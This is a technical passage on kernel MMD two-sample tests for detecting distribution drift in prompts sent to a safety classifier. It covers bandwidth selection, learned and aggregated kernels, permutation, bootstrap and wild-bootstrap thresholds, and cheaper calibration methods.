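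The median bandwidth can also fail when the data form clusters. In Zaremba and colleagues' grids, the median distance reflects the distance between clusters, but the change is in the shape of each cluster, at a much smaller scale. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) reports poor performance on similar data when the only candidates were a linear kernel and a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. Prompts cluster by topic, so the test could, for example, miss a change in the wording of questions about medicines if the mixture of topics stayed the same.

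Yang also measured the effect of a badly chosen bandwidth, again with random Fourier features and synthetic embeddings rather than embeddings of real text, using 200 trials per setting. At half the median bandwidth and above, the power was 1.0 for both mild and severe drift. At a quarter of the median, it was 0.515 for severe drift and 0.065 for mild drift. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.085 across the bandwidths, so at a quarter of the median the test flagged mild drift about as often as it raised false alarms.

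Yang concludes that the median heuristic is a robust default, but a calculation suggests that the random features caused most of this collapse in power. At a quarter of the median bandwidth, a typical pair has a similarity of exp(−8), or about 0.0003, but 500 random features estimate each similarity with an error of about 0.045. If the coordinates were independent and normal, Yang used 500 features here as in the comparison with exact MMD, and the drifts had the sizes implied by that comparison, then the predicted power is 0.06 for mild drift and 0.52 for severe drift, very close to what Yang measured. Under the same assumptions, the exact kernel would detect the mild drift almost every time.

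At a tenth of the median bandwidth, even the exact kernel's signal-to-noise ratio on such data is about an eighth of its ratio at the median. Narrow bandwidths are therefore especially risky with random features, though drawing more features would help.

### What determines power

To choose a kernel systematically, the operator needs a formula for power. Liu and colleagues give one for two samples of n points each. If the distributions differ and n is large, the unbiased estimate is approximately normal around the true squared MMD, with standard deviation τ/√n. Here τ measures how strongly the estimate depends on which points happen to be in the samples. It follows that:

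power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/τ − r/(√n · τ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and r is the threshold for n times the estimate. As n grows, r approaches a constant, so the first term increases and the second shrinks to zero. For example, if the squared MMD is 0.02, τ is 0.1 and r is 1, the power is 0.50 with n = 50, 0.84 with n = 100 and 0.98 with n = 200.

In large samples the first term dominates, so the best kernel is approximately the one with the largest ratio MMD²/τ. Maximising MMD alone is a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies the squared MMD, the noise and the threshold by 100 without changing the test's decisions. The formula is less reliable for a small change in a small window, because most of the variation there would occur even without a change.

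### Learning a kernel from data

The ratio depends on both distributions, so the operator has to estimate it from samples of each. Using the same data to choose the kernel and run the test leads to too many false alarms. An operator who tried 20 kernels on an unchanged window and kept the most significant result would have a false alarm rate of 64% instead of 5% if the 20 tests were independent.

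Liu and colleagues therefore split the data. They train the kernel on one part to maximise an estimate of MMD²/τ, then freeze it and run an ordinary permutation test on the other part. Their kernel contains a neural network, so training adjusts the features as well as the bandwidth. The table gives the power they measured at α = 0.05 for this deep kernel, a Gaussian kernel on the raw data with its bandwidth tuned in the same way, and a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart, with its accuracy as the test statistic.

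| Comparison | Test samples per side | Tuned Gaussian | Classifier accuracy | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 200 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 400 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 3,000 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

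The deep kernel gained most on images, where distances between raw inputs mean little, and almost nothing on the collision data, which have only four dimensions. Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of the features from that of the training objective. With a Gaussian kernel on learned features, average power over four problems was 0.53 when training maximised MMD alone, 0.58 when it minimised an ordinary classification loss, and 0.73 when it maximised the ratio. Their complete deep kernel reached 0.76.

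The classifier test in the table is closely related to MMD. Liu and colleagues show that the classifier's accuracy minus one half equals the MMD for a crude kernel that depends only on whether the classifier assigns both points to one chosen sample, and so discards the classifier's confidence.

Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, use a model's confidence without a kernel. They train a model on half of the data to predict 1 for points from one sample and 0 for points from the other, then test on the remaining half whether the average prediction differs between the samples. They prove that minimising the squared error of these predictions also maximises the signal-to-noise ratio that determines the test's power, so standard automated tools can do the training. Their test was competitive on a range of shifts in images of digits and photographs, without manual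 tuning.

A monitor with a window of 100 prompts is a hard case for all these methods. An even split leaves only 50 prompts for the test, which in the worked example above lowers the power from 0.84 to 0.50 unless the learned kernel raises the ratio enough to compensate. Learning a good kernel from the other 50 is also difficult. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that with too few training samples, the ratio is poorly estimated and the kernel overfits.

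An operator can use the whole window for the test, without splitting it, by training the kernel before deployment on examples of expected changes, such as Portuguese prompts or known jailbreaks. This should raise the test's power against those changes, but it can lower its power against others, because training favours features that distinguish the examples.

### Combining several bandwidths

A test can also use many bandwidths at once and correct for multiple testing, which requires neither a data split nor examples of changed traffic. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test, MMDAgg, which runs a separate MMD test for each bandwidth in a collection and signals a change if any of them rejects at a stricter level than α.

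The simplest correction divides α by the number of bandwidths, so at α = 0.05, ten bandwidths would each be tested at 0.005. This is too strict, because neighbouring bandwidths give nearly the same statistic and their false alarms mostly coincide. MMDAgg instead simulates the null hypothesis by resampling and searches for the least strict levels that keep the chance of any false alarm at α. Schrab and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is controlled at any sample size, which matters for small windows.

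Schrab and colleagues found that MMDAgg was significantly more powerful than other leading MMD tests on smooth synthetic distributions, and that it nearly matched the power of tests that use neural networks on real images. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) proposes a test that combines the statistics into one number, taking their correlations into account, and reports better power than MMDAgg on a range of synthetic changes. Each comparison comes from the developers of the winning test, so the ranking is less certain than the general benefit of using several bandwidths.

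MMD-FUSE merges the estimates before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives its formula for r kernels with equal weight:

(1/λ) · log[(1/r) · Σ exp(λ · MMD²ₖ)]

The sum runs over the kernels, and λ is a positive constant. The result lies between the average of the estimates and the largest of them. For example, estimates of 0.01 and 0.05 with λ = 100 give 0.043. Using the largest estimate instead has two drawbacks. It goes up as the operator adds kernels, whether or not they are relevant, and the bandwidths with the largest scale can dominate it. A permutation test that repeats the whole calculation on each reshuffle still keeps the false alarm rate correct, but the irrelevant kernels reduce the test's power.

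For the safety classifier, a reasonable collection of bandwidths would include the median distance in the reference sample and several multiples and fractions of it. The monitor computes the distance between two embeddings only once, so each further bandwidth adds one exponential per pair. Calibration accounts for most of the extra computation. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), for example, runs MMDAgg with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples for each test. A monitor that fixes its bandwidths and thresholds in advance would calibrate only once, before deployment.

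## Setting the alarm threshold by permutation and bootstrap

A squared MMD of 0.01 between the window and the reference sample is hard to interpret until the operator knows what values ordinary traffic produces. Many tests have thresholds listed in textbooks, but for MMD the monitor has to estimate the threshold from data.

### Why no table of critical values exists

The feature lists of ordinary prompts vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be their variances along a set of directions in which they are uncorrelated, the equivalent of principal components. If the window and the reference share one distribution, the gap between their average lists along direction i has mean zero and variance λᵢ(1/m + 1/w), and in large samples it is approximately normal. The squared MMD is the sum of the squares of these gaps, and the unbiased formula removes their expected total. So as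 both samples grow:

[mw/(m + w)] · MMD² → λ₁(z₁² − 1) + λ₂(z₂² − 1) + …

Here z₁, z₂, … are independent standard normal variables. Their squares have chi-squared distributions, so the limit is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on both the kernel and the data distribution (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022, *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*). They are unknown because the exact distribution of ordinary prompts is unknown.

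With a Gaussian kernel, the weights sum to 1 − s, where s is the expected similarity of two independent prompts. The table gives the large-sample threshold for α = 0.05 under three assumptions about how the variation is spread, using s = 0.6, a reference of 10,000 prompts and a window of 100.

| How the feature lists vary | Threshold for the squared MMD |
|---|---|
| Along one direction | 0.0115 |
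| Equally along 10 directions | 0.0034 |
| Equally along 100 directions | 0.0010 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 12, although the kernel, the sample sizes and the average similarity are the same. A t-test does not have this problem because it has only one unknown variance, and dividing by the standard error removes it.

### Formulas for the threshold

Several formulas give a threshold without resampling. Gretton and colleagues derived some from large-deviation bounds, which limit how far an average can stray from its expected value, whatever the distribution. These thresholds are always safe but far too high. For two samples of 100 and a kernel between 0 and 1, one of the bounds gives a threshold of about 0.24 for the biased squared MMD, whereas the correct large-sample threshold is at most about 0.03 if s is 0.6.

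Other methods fit a standard curve, such as a gamma distribution, to the first few moments of the null distribution. Shekhar and colleagues point out that these fits are not guaranteed to be accurate even in large samples. A spectral method estimates the weights from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of points. It is correct in the large-sample limit for a fixed kernel, but it needs a full eigendecomposition, and nobody has shown that it works when the bandwidth changes with the sample size.

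When many directions contribute and none dominates, the weighted sum is close to normal. In a paper on samples with missing values, *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data*, Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2024) repeat earlier advice that a normal approximation is good enough with at least 25 points per sample and at least 50 dimensions. This could be too optimistic for embeddings, whose effective dimension is usually far below their number of coordinates. The error relative to α also grows as α shrinks. At α = 0.001, a normal threshold gives a false alarm rate of about 0.3% if the variation is spread equally over 100 directions, and about 2% if it lies along one.

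### The permutation test

The permutation test uses the prompts themselves to find out what chance produces:

1. Compute the statistic for the real reference and the real window. Call it T₀.
2. Put all m + w embeddings into one pool and forget which sample each came from.
3. Shuffle the pool. Call the first m embeddings the reference and the other w the window.
4. Compute the same statistic for this arrangement.
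5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B reshuffled values, T₁ to T_B.
6. Compute the p-value, (1 + the number of reshuffled values at least as large as T₀) / (B + 1).
7. Raise the alarm if the p-value is at or below α.

With B = 999 and α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when T₀ is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values.

This controls the false alarm rate because, when the null hypothesis is true, T₀ is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. Under the null, the pool holds m + w independent draws from one distribution, so every order of the pool is equally likely. The original arrangement is therefore a random ordering of the same prompts, just like the B reshuffled ones.

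The test fires only when T₀ ranks among the top α(B + 1) values, which happens with probability at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value. The guarantee doesn't require large samples, normal data or a particular kernel, so it holds even for a window of five prompts.

This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the data doesn't change its joint distribution. Dependence between nearby prompts breaks exchangeability. For example, if one user sends 30 similar prompts in a row, they are all in the window, but a reshuffle scatters them. The usual remedy is the wild bootstrap.

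The choice of bandwidth can also slightly break the guarantee. The guarantee holds if the bandwidth is the median distance over the whole pool, because that median is the same for every reshuffle. A bandwidth set from the reference alone, which is an option in Seldon's Alibi Detect, fits the real reference a little better than it fits the reshuffled ones. With one bandwidth and thousands of reference prompts, the effect should be negligible.

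### Finishing the hand example

The earlier example had the reference {0, 1, 2, 3}, the window {4, 5, 6, 7} and an unbiased squared MMD of 0.586. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight numbers form the reference, few enough to try them all instead of sampling.

Only two arrangements reach 0.586, the real one and the one with the two samples swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, so the test raises an alarm at α = 0.05. The formula's extra 1 is unnecessary here because the 70 arrangements already include the real one.

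The next largest value is 0.367, which comes from splits such as {0, 1, 2, 7} against {3, 4, 5, 6}. Four arrangements have this value and two have a larger one, so its p-value is 6/70, or 0.086. On these eight numbers, the test can therefore fire for only two of the 70 arrangements, and its false alarm rate is 2.9%, not 5%. Very small samples leave some of the permitted α unused in this way. The alternating split from earlier, {0, 2, 4, 6} against {1, 3, 5, 7}, has the smallest value, −0.402, and a p-value of 1.

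### How many reshuffles

The extra 1 in the p-value formula counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, a p-value can be zero, which B reshuffles cannot justify. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that the published algorithm of Liu and colleagues omits the 1. The relative error is small at α = 0.05 but grows as α shrinks. With B = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the alarm should sound only when no reshuffled value exceeds T₀. Leaving out the 1 also lets it sound when exactly one does, which doubles the false alarm rate to 0.2%.

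With B reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a test at level α needs at least 1/α − 1 reshuffles, which is 19 for α = 0.05 and 999 for α = 0.001. An operator who tests a fresh window every hour and tolerates about one false alarm a year needs α near 1/8,760, or 0.00011, and so at least 8,759 reshuffles.

If α(B + 1) isn't a whole number, the test is slightly stricter than intended. At α = 0.05, 200 reshuffles give a false alarm rate of 10/201, or 4.98%, whereas 199 give exactly 5% if there are no ties. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) removes the discrepancy with a randomised rule that fires with a suitable probability when T₀ is on the borderline. This is useful for theory, but few operators would want borderline alarms to be decided at random.

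More reshuffles also make the test result more stable. For a window whose true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.015 with 200 reshuffles and 0.007 with 1,000, so running the test twice on the same window can raise an alarm only once. The false alarm rate is correct with either number of reshuffles, but somebody investigating an alarm will want to reproduce it, so the monitor should save its random seed.

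### What papers mean by "bootstrap"

Papers on MMD use "bootstrap" for three different procedures:

| Procedure | What the monitor resamples | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled permutation | Reshuffles reference and window together, without replacement | At most α at any sample size |
| Pooled bootstrap | Draws both samples from the pool, with replacement | Approaches α as the samples grow |
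| Reference-only calibration | Draws pseudo-windows from the reference, before deployment | Near α if the reference is large |

Only the pooled bootstrap is a bootstrap in the strict sense. Its guarantee is weaker than that of pooled permutation, and *Data augmented bootstrap* (Huang, 2026) explains why. Reordering exchangeable data leaves the distribution of the statistic unchanged, so a permutation test is valid at every sample size. Drawing with replacement repeats some points and omits others, which changes the distribution slightly, and this change disappears only as the sample grows.

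The size of the error depends on how often duplicates occur. Suppose both samples hold 100 prompts, s is 0.6, and the variation is spread equally over 100 directions. Two draws from the pool of 200 are the same prompt with probability 1/200, and such a pair has a similarity of 1, far above what different prompts usually have. By calculation, these duplicates raise the variance of the resampled statistic by about half, which makes the threshold too high and lowers the false alarm rate to about 2%. With a reference of 10,000 and a window of 100, the variance rises by only 1%, and the two pooled procedures give practically the same threshold.

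### Resampling each sample separately

Setting an alarm threshold requires the distribution of the statistic when traffic has not changed. The bootstrap commonly used for error bars does not estimate this distribution. It resamples the reference and the window separately, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic many times, so any change in traffic between them remains in the resampled data.

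Suppose every prompt in the window is in Portuguese and every reference prompt is in English. Every resampled window is then also in Portuguese, and every resampled reference is in English, so the resampled statistics are about as large as the real one. The test therefore almost never fires, however large the change is.

In the hand example, the unbiased statistic averages 0.911 over such resamples, which equals the earlier biased estimate because duplicates bring the diagonal terms back. Most resampled values exceed the real 0.586, although no other split of these eight numbers separates the samples better. Pooling avoids this by drawing both resampled groups from the same mixture of Portuguese and English.

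### Fixing one threshold in advance

Reference-only calibration happens once, before any live window arrives. The operator draws w prompts at random from the reference as a pseudo-window, computes the statistic between them and the remaining m − w prompts, and repeats this B times. The threshold is the value that a fraction α of the results exceed. Each live window then needs only one evaluation of the statistic, and the prompts being tested can't influence the threshold. Leong's 1,000 reshuffles of the reference embeddings use the same principle.

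The pseudo-windows must be the same size as the real ones, because the statistic's spread under the null hypothesis is proportional to 1/m + 1/w, where m is the number of reference prompts and w is the window size. With 10,000 reference prompts and windows of 100, the sum is 0.0101. Splitting the reference into two halves of 5,000 instead gives a sum of 0.0004 and a threshold about 25 times too low. The unbiased statistic would then set off an alarm on 29% of ordinary windows if the variation lay along one direction, and on 45% if it were spread equally over 100 directions.

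Removing the pseudo-window also shrinks the reference, which matters if the reference is small. With 500 reference prompts and a window of 200, calibration compares 200 prompts with 300, while live tests compare 200 with 500, so the threshold is about 19% too high.

Even with the right sizes, the false alarm rate depends on which reference prompts the operator happened to collect. Their average differs a little from the true average of ordinary traffic, and that same error affects the test on every future window. The table shows the effect in the simplest case, where all the variation lies along one direction. The window holds 100 prompts, and the threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5% averaged over all possible references.

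| Reference prompts | Rate if the reference average is exactly right | Rate if it is off by two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 5.3% |

If the reference is only as large as the window, the monitor can therefore raise false alarms hardly ever or constantly, and the calibration doesn't show which. Estimating the threshold from the same reference adds further error. Increasing B doesn't help, because a reference of 1,000 prompts contains only ten separate windows of 100, however often the operator reshuffles it.

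Pooled permutation has the same problem. Its guarantee holds on average over draws of both the reference and the window, but a monitor keeps one reference for months. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note a similar effect in their detector for single images, which compares each image's score with the scores of 2,000 clean images. Its false alarm rate equals the target on average over sets of clean images, but the rate for any one set varies, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point at a target of 5%.

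The practical remedy is a large reference. The operator can also check the threshold by counting how often the test fires on ordinary prompts that were used in neither the reference nor the calibration.

### Making permutation cheaper

A naive permutation test repeats the whole calculation for every reshuffle. In the running example, the pool holds 10,100 prompts and has about 102 million ordered pairs, so 1,000 reshuffles require summing about 100 billion similarities for each window tested.

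When the window is small, the monitor can avoid most of this work without approximation by reusing stored similarities and sums. It stores the similarity of every pair of reference prompts, which takes about 400 megabytes. When a window arrives, it computes the roughly one million similarities between window and reference, and adds up each prompt's total similarity to the rest of the pool. For each reshuffle, it then adds up only the 100 × 100 similarities inside the new pseudo-window. Subtracting this sum from the combined totals of the 100 members gives the cross sum. Subtracting the pseudo-window sum once and the cross sum twice from the grand total gives the sum within the pseudo-reference. Each reshuffle uses about 10,000 similarities instead of 102 million.

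The monitor can also stop reshuffling early. With B = 999 and α = 0.05, the alarm can't sound once 50 reshuffled values have reached T₀, so stopping there never changes the decision. On unchanged traffic, this cuts the average number of reshuffles from 999 to about 200.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reduce the computation when both samples are large by shuffling bins of points instead of individual points. They divide the pool into s bins of equal size, each from a single sample. After one pass through the data to compute the total similarity between each pair of bins, B reshuffles take about Bs² operations instead of Bn², where n is the size of the pool. With two samples of 10,000, 1,000 reshuffles and 128 bins, that is 16 million operations instead of 400 billion. The false alarm guarantee still holds because bins are as exchangeable as single points.

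Using too few bins reduces the test's power. Eight bins, four from each sample, allow only 70 arrangements, as in the hand example. For bounded kernels such as the Gaussian, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the test detects differences at the best possible rate with a number of bins that doesn't grow with the sample size, as long as neither sample is much larger than the other. At α = 0.05, their condition requires at least 14 bins in the smaller sample, and more if the target power is high. A window of 100 prompts could therefore have at most seven per bin, and the bookkeeping described above is already fast enough for a window that small.

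### A test that needs no permutations

Shekhar and colleagues change the statistic so that its null distribution is known. Ordinary MMD multiplies the difference between the two kernel means by itself, and this squaring produces the chi-squared variables. Their version, cross-MMD, multiplies two independent estimates of the difference:

1. Split the reference into two halves, and do the same with the window.
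2. Use the second halves to estimate the witness function (average similarity to the reference minus average similarity to the window).
3. Evaluate this function on every prompt in the first halves.
4. Compare the average for the reference prompts with the average for the window prompts, and divide the difference by its standard error.

The result is a kind of t-statistic. If nothing has changed, the second halves give an arbitrary direction unrelated to the first halves, so the averages differ only by chance. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the statistic approaches a standard normal distribution, even if the bandwidth changes with the sample size, so the threshold at α = 0.05 is always 1.645. In their simulations, the null distribution stayed close to normal in 10 and in 500 dimensions, with equal samples and with one sample ten times as large as the other.

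The test is hundreds of times faster than one that recomputes the statistic for every permutation, but splitting the data wastes some of its information. Shekhar and colleagues put the loss at a factor of √2 and give a formula for translating between the two tests. At α = 0.05 it reads:

power of the permutation test ≈ Φ(√2 · (Φ⁻¹(power of cross-MMD) + 1.645) − 1.645)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When the permutation test has a power of 0.80, the formula gives cross-MMD a power of about 0.55. The cross-MMD paper describes this loss as slight, but a monitor would miss 45% of such changes instead of 20%. With 200 points per sample, cross-MMD still did much better than block averaging, the other way of getting a normal threshold.

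Cross-MMD is most useful when both samples contain many thousands of points. A window of 100 prompts leaves 50 in each half. At that size, the normal threshold is only approximate, and permutation is fast enough to use instead.

An operator might still be interested in cross-MMD because its false alarm rate stays correct in large samples even if the two halves come from different conditions, as long as the reference and the window match within each half. For example, one half could hold daytime prompts and the other night-time prompts. Ordinary MMD can achieve the same if the reshuffles keep daytime and night-time prompts separate.

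### Clean calibration

Pooled permutation has a weakness when the window differs from the reference, because the pool then contains changed prompts. These affect the reshuffled values that the real statistic has to exceed. With equal sample sizes, half the pool comes from the window.

CADet (Guille-Escuret et al.) proposes a variant called MMD with clean calibration, or MMD-CC, which uses two separate clean sets and the set under test. It computes the observed statistic between one clean set and the set under test, but it gets the null values by repeatedly splitting the combined clean sets at random. The p-value formula is the usual one, with the extra 1. The set under test never enters the null distribution, but the method needs twice as many clean samples.

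This change removes the exact guarantee. The permutation test's proof requires the real value and the reshuffled values to come from arrangements of the same points. In MMD-CC, they come from overlapping but different sets, so the real value is no longer one more random arrangement. The method is close to reference-only calibration and should hold its level approximately when the clean sets are large, but this is unproven, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues report no false alarm rate for it. They also state that the statistic is normal under the null hypothesis, which is wrong in general, but the procedure doesn't rely on normality.

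The gain in power depends on the sample size. The table compares the two methods on the photographs described earlier. The rows for CIFAR-10.1 give the power at α = 0.05 with self-supervised features. The other rows give how often a batch of attacked images ranked above an ordinary batch (0.5 is chance level).

| Task | Images per set | Ordinary MMD | MMD-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 | 200 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
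| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 | 100 | 0.325 | 0.304 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| Attacked images, self-supervised features | 3 | 0.352 | 0.705 |
| Attacked images, self-supervised features | 20 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Attacked images, label-trained features | 20 | 0.575 | 0.858 |

MMD-CC was slightly worse with 50 or more images. With 3 to 20, it was better in most comparisons and much better on attacked images. The small-batch figures measure how well each method ranks batches, not how often either test would raise an alarm at a fixed α.

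Clean calibration does little to improve the safety classifier's monitor. With 10,000 reference prompts and a window of 100, the pool is already 99% reference prompts, so removing the window changes the threshold very little. An operator with only a few hundred reference prompts might gain more, but would have few to spare for a second clean set.

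## The wild bootstrap for inputs that depend on one another

Live inputs often arrive in related groups, which violates the exchangeability that the permutation test assumes. For example, one user may ask several follow-up questions in a session, a camera may record nearly the same scene in successive frames, or a script may try dozens of variants of one prompt. The wild bootstrap can set the test threshold while accounting for this dependence.

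### Why reshuffling sets the threshold too low

Suppose every window of 100 prompts contains 30 nearly identical prompts from some busy user and 70 unrelated prompts. Because the 30 shift the window's average embedding in the same direction, that average varies about as much as an average of ten independent prompts.

Reshuffling hides this variation because, once the window is mixed with 10,000 reference prompts, a reshuffled window rarely contains more than one of the 30. The reshuffled statistics therefore vary like those of 100 independent prompts, and the threshold is far too low. If the features are normally distributed, a test with a target of 5% fires on about 53% of such windows when the variation lies along one direction, and on more than 99% when it is spread equally over ten. These are false alarms, because the overall traffic is the same and only the busy user changes from window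 to window.

### The procedure for samples of equal size

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, adapted an existing method for time series to MMD. With n reference prompts x₁, …, xₙ and n window prompts y₁, …, yₙ, both in order of arrival, it works as follows:

1. Pair each xᵢ with yᵢ.
2. Compute the n × n matrix H, whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).
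3. Average all the entries of H. The result is the real statistic, the biased estimate of the squared MMD.
4. Draw one random weight Wᵢ for each pair, with mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Multiply each entry Hᵢⱼ by WᵢWⱼ and average again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 B times. Raise the alarm if the real statistic exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the weighted ones.

The method works because Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of two difference vectors, dᵢ and dⱼ. The vector dᵢ is the kernel's feature list for xᵢ minus its feature list for yᵢ, and the real statistic is the squared length of the average dᵢ. If the distribution has not changed, each dᵢ has mean zero, and multiplying it by Wᵢ preserves its mean and variance, so the weighted statistics vary in roughly the same way as the real one. If the distribution has changed, all the dᵢ share a nonzero mean. The real average keeps that mean, but the positive and negative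 weights mostly cancel it in the weighted averages, so the real statistic is larger than most of the weighted ones.

### Independent weights and swapped pairs

The simplest weights are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. Swapping xᵢ and yᵢ reverses the sign of dᵢ, so giving pair i a weight of −1 has the same effect as swapping its two prompts between the samples. Glaser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models*, prove this by checking each combination of signs. They needed it to compare real protein sequences with sequences a model had designed for the same structures.

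The earlier hand example shows the equivalence. Pairing 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7 gives an average entry of 0.911, the biased estimate found there. The weights 1, −1, 1, −1 give 0.156, which is also the biased estimate for {0, 5, 2, 7} against {4, 1, 6, 3}.

Four pairs allow only 16 sets of signs, compared with 70 ways to split eight numbers freely. Reversing every sign leaves the statistic unchanged, so two of the 16 sets reach 0.911 and the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.029 on the same data. A swap test needs at least six pairs to reject at α = 0.05.

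If the pairs are independent and the distribution has not changed, swapping the two members of a pair does not alter the distribution of the data. Glaser and colleagues use this to prove that the false alarm rate is exactly α at any sample size, with a randomised rule for borderline cases. Huang treats these sign flips in the same framework as permutations.

But independent signs don't handle dependent prompts, because they scatter a run of 30 similar prompts between the two samples, much as reshuffling does. Neighbouring pairs need similar weights to keep such a run together.

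### Correlated weights

Chwialkowski and colleagues generate the weights one after another:

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · ε_t

Here W₀ and all the ε_t are independent standard normal variables. Each weight is a fraction of the previous one plus new noise, and the two coefficients keep the variance at 1. Weights r positions apart have a correlation of e^(−r/l), which falls to 0.37 at r = l. A larger l therefore makes the correlation extend over more positions.

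Weighting multiplies the covariance between dᵢ and dⱼ by the correlation between Wᵢ and Wⱼ. If l is large compared with the length of the dependence, that correlation is close to 1 wherever the dependence matters, so the weighted data vary almost as the original data do. If l is too small, the weights remove the dependence and the threshold is too low.

A very large l causes a different problem. With l = 20 and only 100 pairs, the weights often stay mostly positive or mostly negative for the whole window, so they don't cancel the common part of the dᵢ. A real change then raises the threshold along with the statistic.

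The table gives calculated values for both errors. The false alarm rates assume long samples in which the dᵢ vary along one direction and neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, which falls geometrically with distance. The last column gives the approximate p-value for 100 pairs when the change is overwhelming.

| l | Correlation of neighbouring weights | False alarm rate at α = 0.05 | Lowest p-value with 100 pairs |
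|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 47% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 15% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 8% | 0.08 |

With l = 20 and a window of 100, the test can hardly ever raise an alarm at α = 0.05, however large the change. Centring the weights, which means subtracting their average from each one, removes this limit because the common part then cancels completely. But centring also removes some of the variation that the threshold should reflect. For 100 weights with l = 20, it reduces their variance by about a third on average, so false alarms become more frequent.

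In theory, l must grow with the sample size but at a slower rate, which does not determine the right value for a particular window. A practical method is to try several values on pairs of samples from normal traffic and keep one whose false alarm rate is close to α. Those samples must have the same dependence as live traffic, because a random selection of stored prompts would break up the sessions and make a small l look adequate.

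### Unequal sizes and the conditions for the guarantee

Pairing 100 window prompts with 100 reference prompts leaves the other 9,900 unused and doubles the variance of the difference between the two averages. Chwialkowski and colleagues therefore give a version without pairs. It uses two independent sets of weights, a₁, …, aₘ for the reference and b₁, …, b_w for the window, and centres each set. The weighted statistic is the sum of three terms:

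- the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all reference pairs, divided by m²;
- plus the sum of bᵢbⱼk(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all window pairs, divided by w²;
- minus twice the sum of aᵢbⱼk(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all cross pairs, divided by mw.

The weights in each sample need to be centred so that they sum to zero. Otherwise, the average feature list of ordinary traffic does not cancel. In the paired version, it cancels inside each dᵢ.

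The first term doesn't involve the window, so the monitor can draw the reference weights before deployment and store that term for every draw. With m = 10,000, w = 100 and B = 1,000, each new window then needs about a billion multiplications, mostly for the cross terms. A modern processor can do these as a single matrix product in a fraction of a second.

Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that this weighted statistic has the same limiting distribution as the real one when nothing has changed. The proof needs several conditions:

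- The kernel is bounded and changes smoothly with its inputs, as the Gaussian kernel does.
- Each series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't drift over time.
- The reference and the window are independent of each other.
- Both samples grow in a fixed proportion.
- Dependence within each series fades quickly with distance. The measure is τ(r), roughly how far one would have to move the points r or more steps ahead to make them independent of the past, and it must shrink faster than 1/r⁶.

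Some of these conditions are doubtful for prompts. Traffic that differs between day and night is not stationary over a few hours, and a weeks-long campaign creates dependence that hardly fades within a window. The result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of α for 100 prompts.

### How close the false alarm rate comes to its target

Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the method on data with known dependence. In one experiment, some samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which draws points from a distribution by updating one coordinate at a time, so each point depends on the last. The parameters they give imply a correlation of about 0.88 between successive points, so 500 points estimate an average about as precisely as 33 independent ones. In the other experiment, the observations were successive periods of a synthetic sound whose waveform slowly changed.

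The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis when the two distributions were the same. All tests used α = 0.05 and l = 20. The paired columns are blank for the sounds because the two samples differed in size.

| Samples compared | Permutation | Paired, plain weights | Paired, centred weights | Unequal-size version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent, 500 each | 4.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
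| Independent and Gibbs, 500 each | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs, 500 each | 68.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Sounds, 300 and 200 | 97.0% | | | 14.5% |
| Sounds, 600 and 400 | 96.5% | | | 12.0% |
| Sounds, 900 and 600 | 99.5% | | | 11.4% |

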